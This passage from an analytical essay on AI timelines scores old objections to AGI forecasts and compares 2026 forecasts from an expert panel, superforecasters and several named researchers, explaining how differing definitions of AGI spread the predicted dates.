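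**Reversed facts.** Kannegieter cited research in which models trained on "A is B" were no more likely to answer A than a random name when asked about B. A fair test would train a current model on invented facts, such as "Ilse Marten wrote *The Glass Orchard*", and then ask who wrote *The Glass Orchard*. Exam scores and mathematical proofs can't settle this objection because it is about recalling reversed facts from training, and the facts needed for a proof can already be in the model's context.

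**Hallucination** is when a model makes up something false that looks right, such as a court case. Kannegieter argued that being mostly reliable isn't enough, but set no error rate that would count as solving the problem, so the objection has no definite score. The further claim that models must stop hallucinating before they can do research is easier to check. It was wrong in mathematics, because people or programs can check proofs and throw out the bad ones. Open-ended research has no such check. The reviewers' rejections there fit Kannegieter's view, but they don't show that hallucination was the reason.

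Kannegieter also wrote that models could produce snippets of code but failed when asked for a simple adjustment. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, models went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That objection, too, largely no longer holds, although project maintainers would still reject many of the changes the models write.

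Kannegieter's main conclusion was that "AGI by 2027" was too optimistic. That conclusion could still be right even though much of the evidence for it is out of date, just as Aschenbrenner could be right about exams and wrong about jobs.

Each side also tends to remember the other's failures. *Situational Awareness* cites the creators of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, who wrote in 2021 that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning. The best models then scored about 5%. Within a year they scored 50%, above the top of the range that professional forecasters had thought likely. The creators were only partly wrong, because they had added that new algorithms would probably be necessary, and new methods such as writing out the steps did help. On the other side, Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, remembers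 someone now famous in Silicon Valley saying in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field in eighteen months. A record that included only one side's failures would be misleading.

### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasts below come from four sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Patel's essay gives his own view. His *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is an interview with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* summarises the AI Futures Project's latest update.

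| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 20 April to 11 May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
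| Erdil | 27 November | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the 80% chance of that agreement by one half gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

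Two of the panel's other forecasts have turned out too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. It happened within about a year, so the forecast scores 0.16. A solution in 2039 would have produced the same score, so the score doesn't reflect how early the solution came. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR had measured 3.1 hours by 8 May. Both forecasts concern work that someone can check, where models have improved fastest, so the panel's caution may be more justified for whole occupations.

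Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and changed his mind largely because of mathematics. He argues that AI research is similar because a researcher can check an idea by measuring, for example, whether it lowers a model's pretraining loss. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is finding measures that models can't game. The rejected papers support Wu's point, although research aimed at a single measurable target may well speed up first.

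Erdil doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. In the interview he put the chance of an explosion at 10–20% over three years. The scores here are squared errors, so lower is better, and Erdil's use the top of his range, 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and no explosion comes before 2029, Erdil scores 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.30. If one does come, they score 0.64 and 0.20.

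Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For instance, clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster. In July Narayanan told Mounk that the effects would take decades, "not months or years". Neither statement sets a measure or a date, so both would be hard to score. A forecast of the median time from discovery to approval for new drugs in 2035 would be easier to score.

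### How definitions spread the dates

Mowshowitz notes that people who argue about "timelines" may be counting the years until an AI system has a certain ability, until it affects the physical world, or until people can no longer change course, so their dates differ. The AI Futures Project has also forecast an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. That could happen while the work of accountants and video editors stayed the same. One person could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2027, the panel's AGI in 2035 and full automation in 2045. If one person quoted only the first of these dates and another quoted only the last, they would seem to disagree by 18 years.

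Comparisons of forecasts often hide differences in how the forecasters define AGI. FutureSearch charts several forecasters under a single definition, and admits that for some of them it is "a bit of a stretch".

But definitions don't explain the whole spread. Patel's standard, the best human experts, is higher than the panel's 90th percentile, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. The panel's conditions on cost and on agreement among its members could account for a few of those years. The panel also answered before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind, and some members might now give earlier dates. Much of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo's probabilities for the same event by the same deadline differ by more than 30 points. Across all the questions in the panel's 2025 surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation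 in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Some of Erdil's forecasts can be checked sooner. By next year he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and that can control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots currently succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI, so the laundry forecast could easily fail. Before the year starts, someone should settle how many attempts the AI gets at each game, and whether the robot must fold laundry in a home it hasn't seen before.
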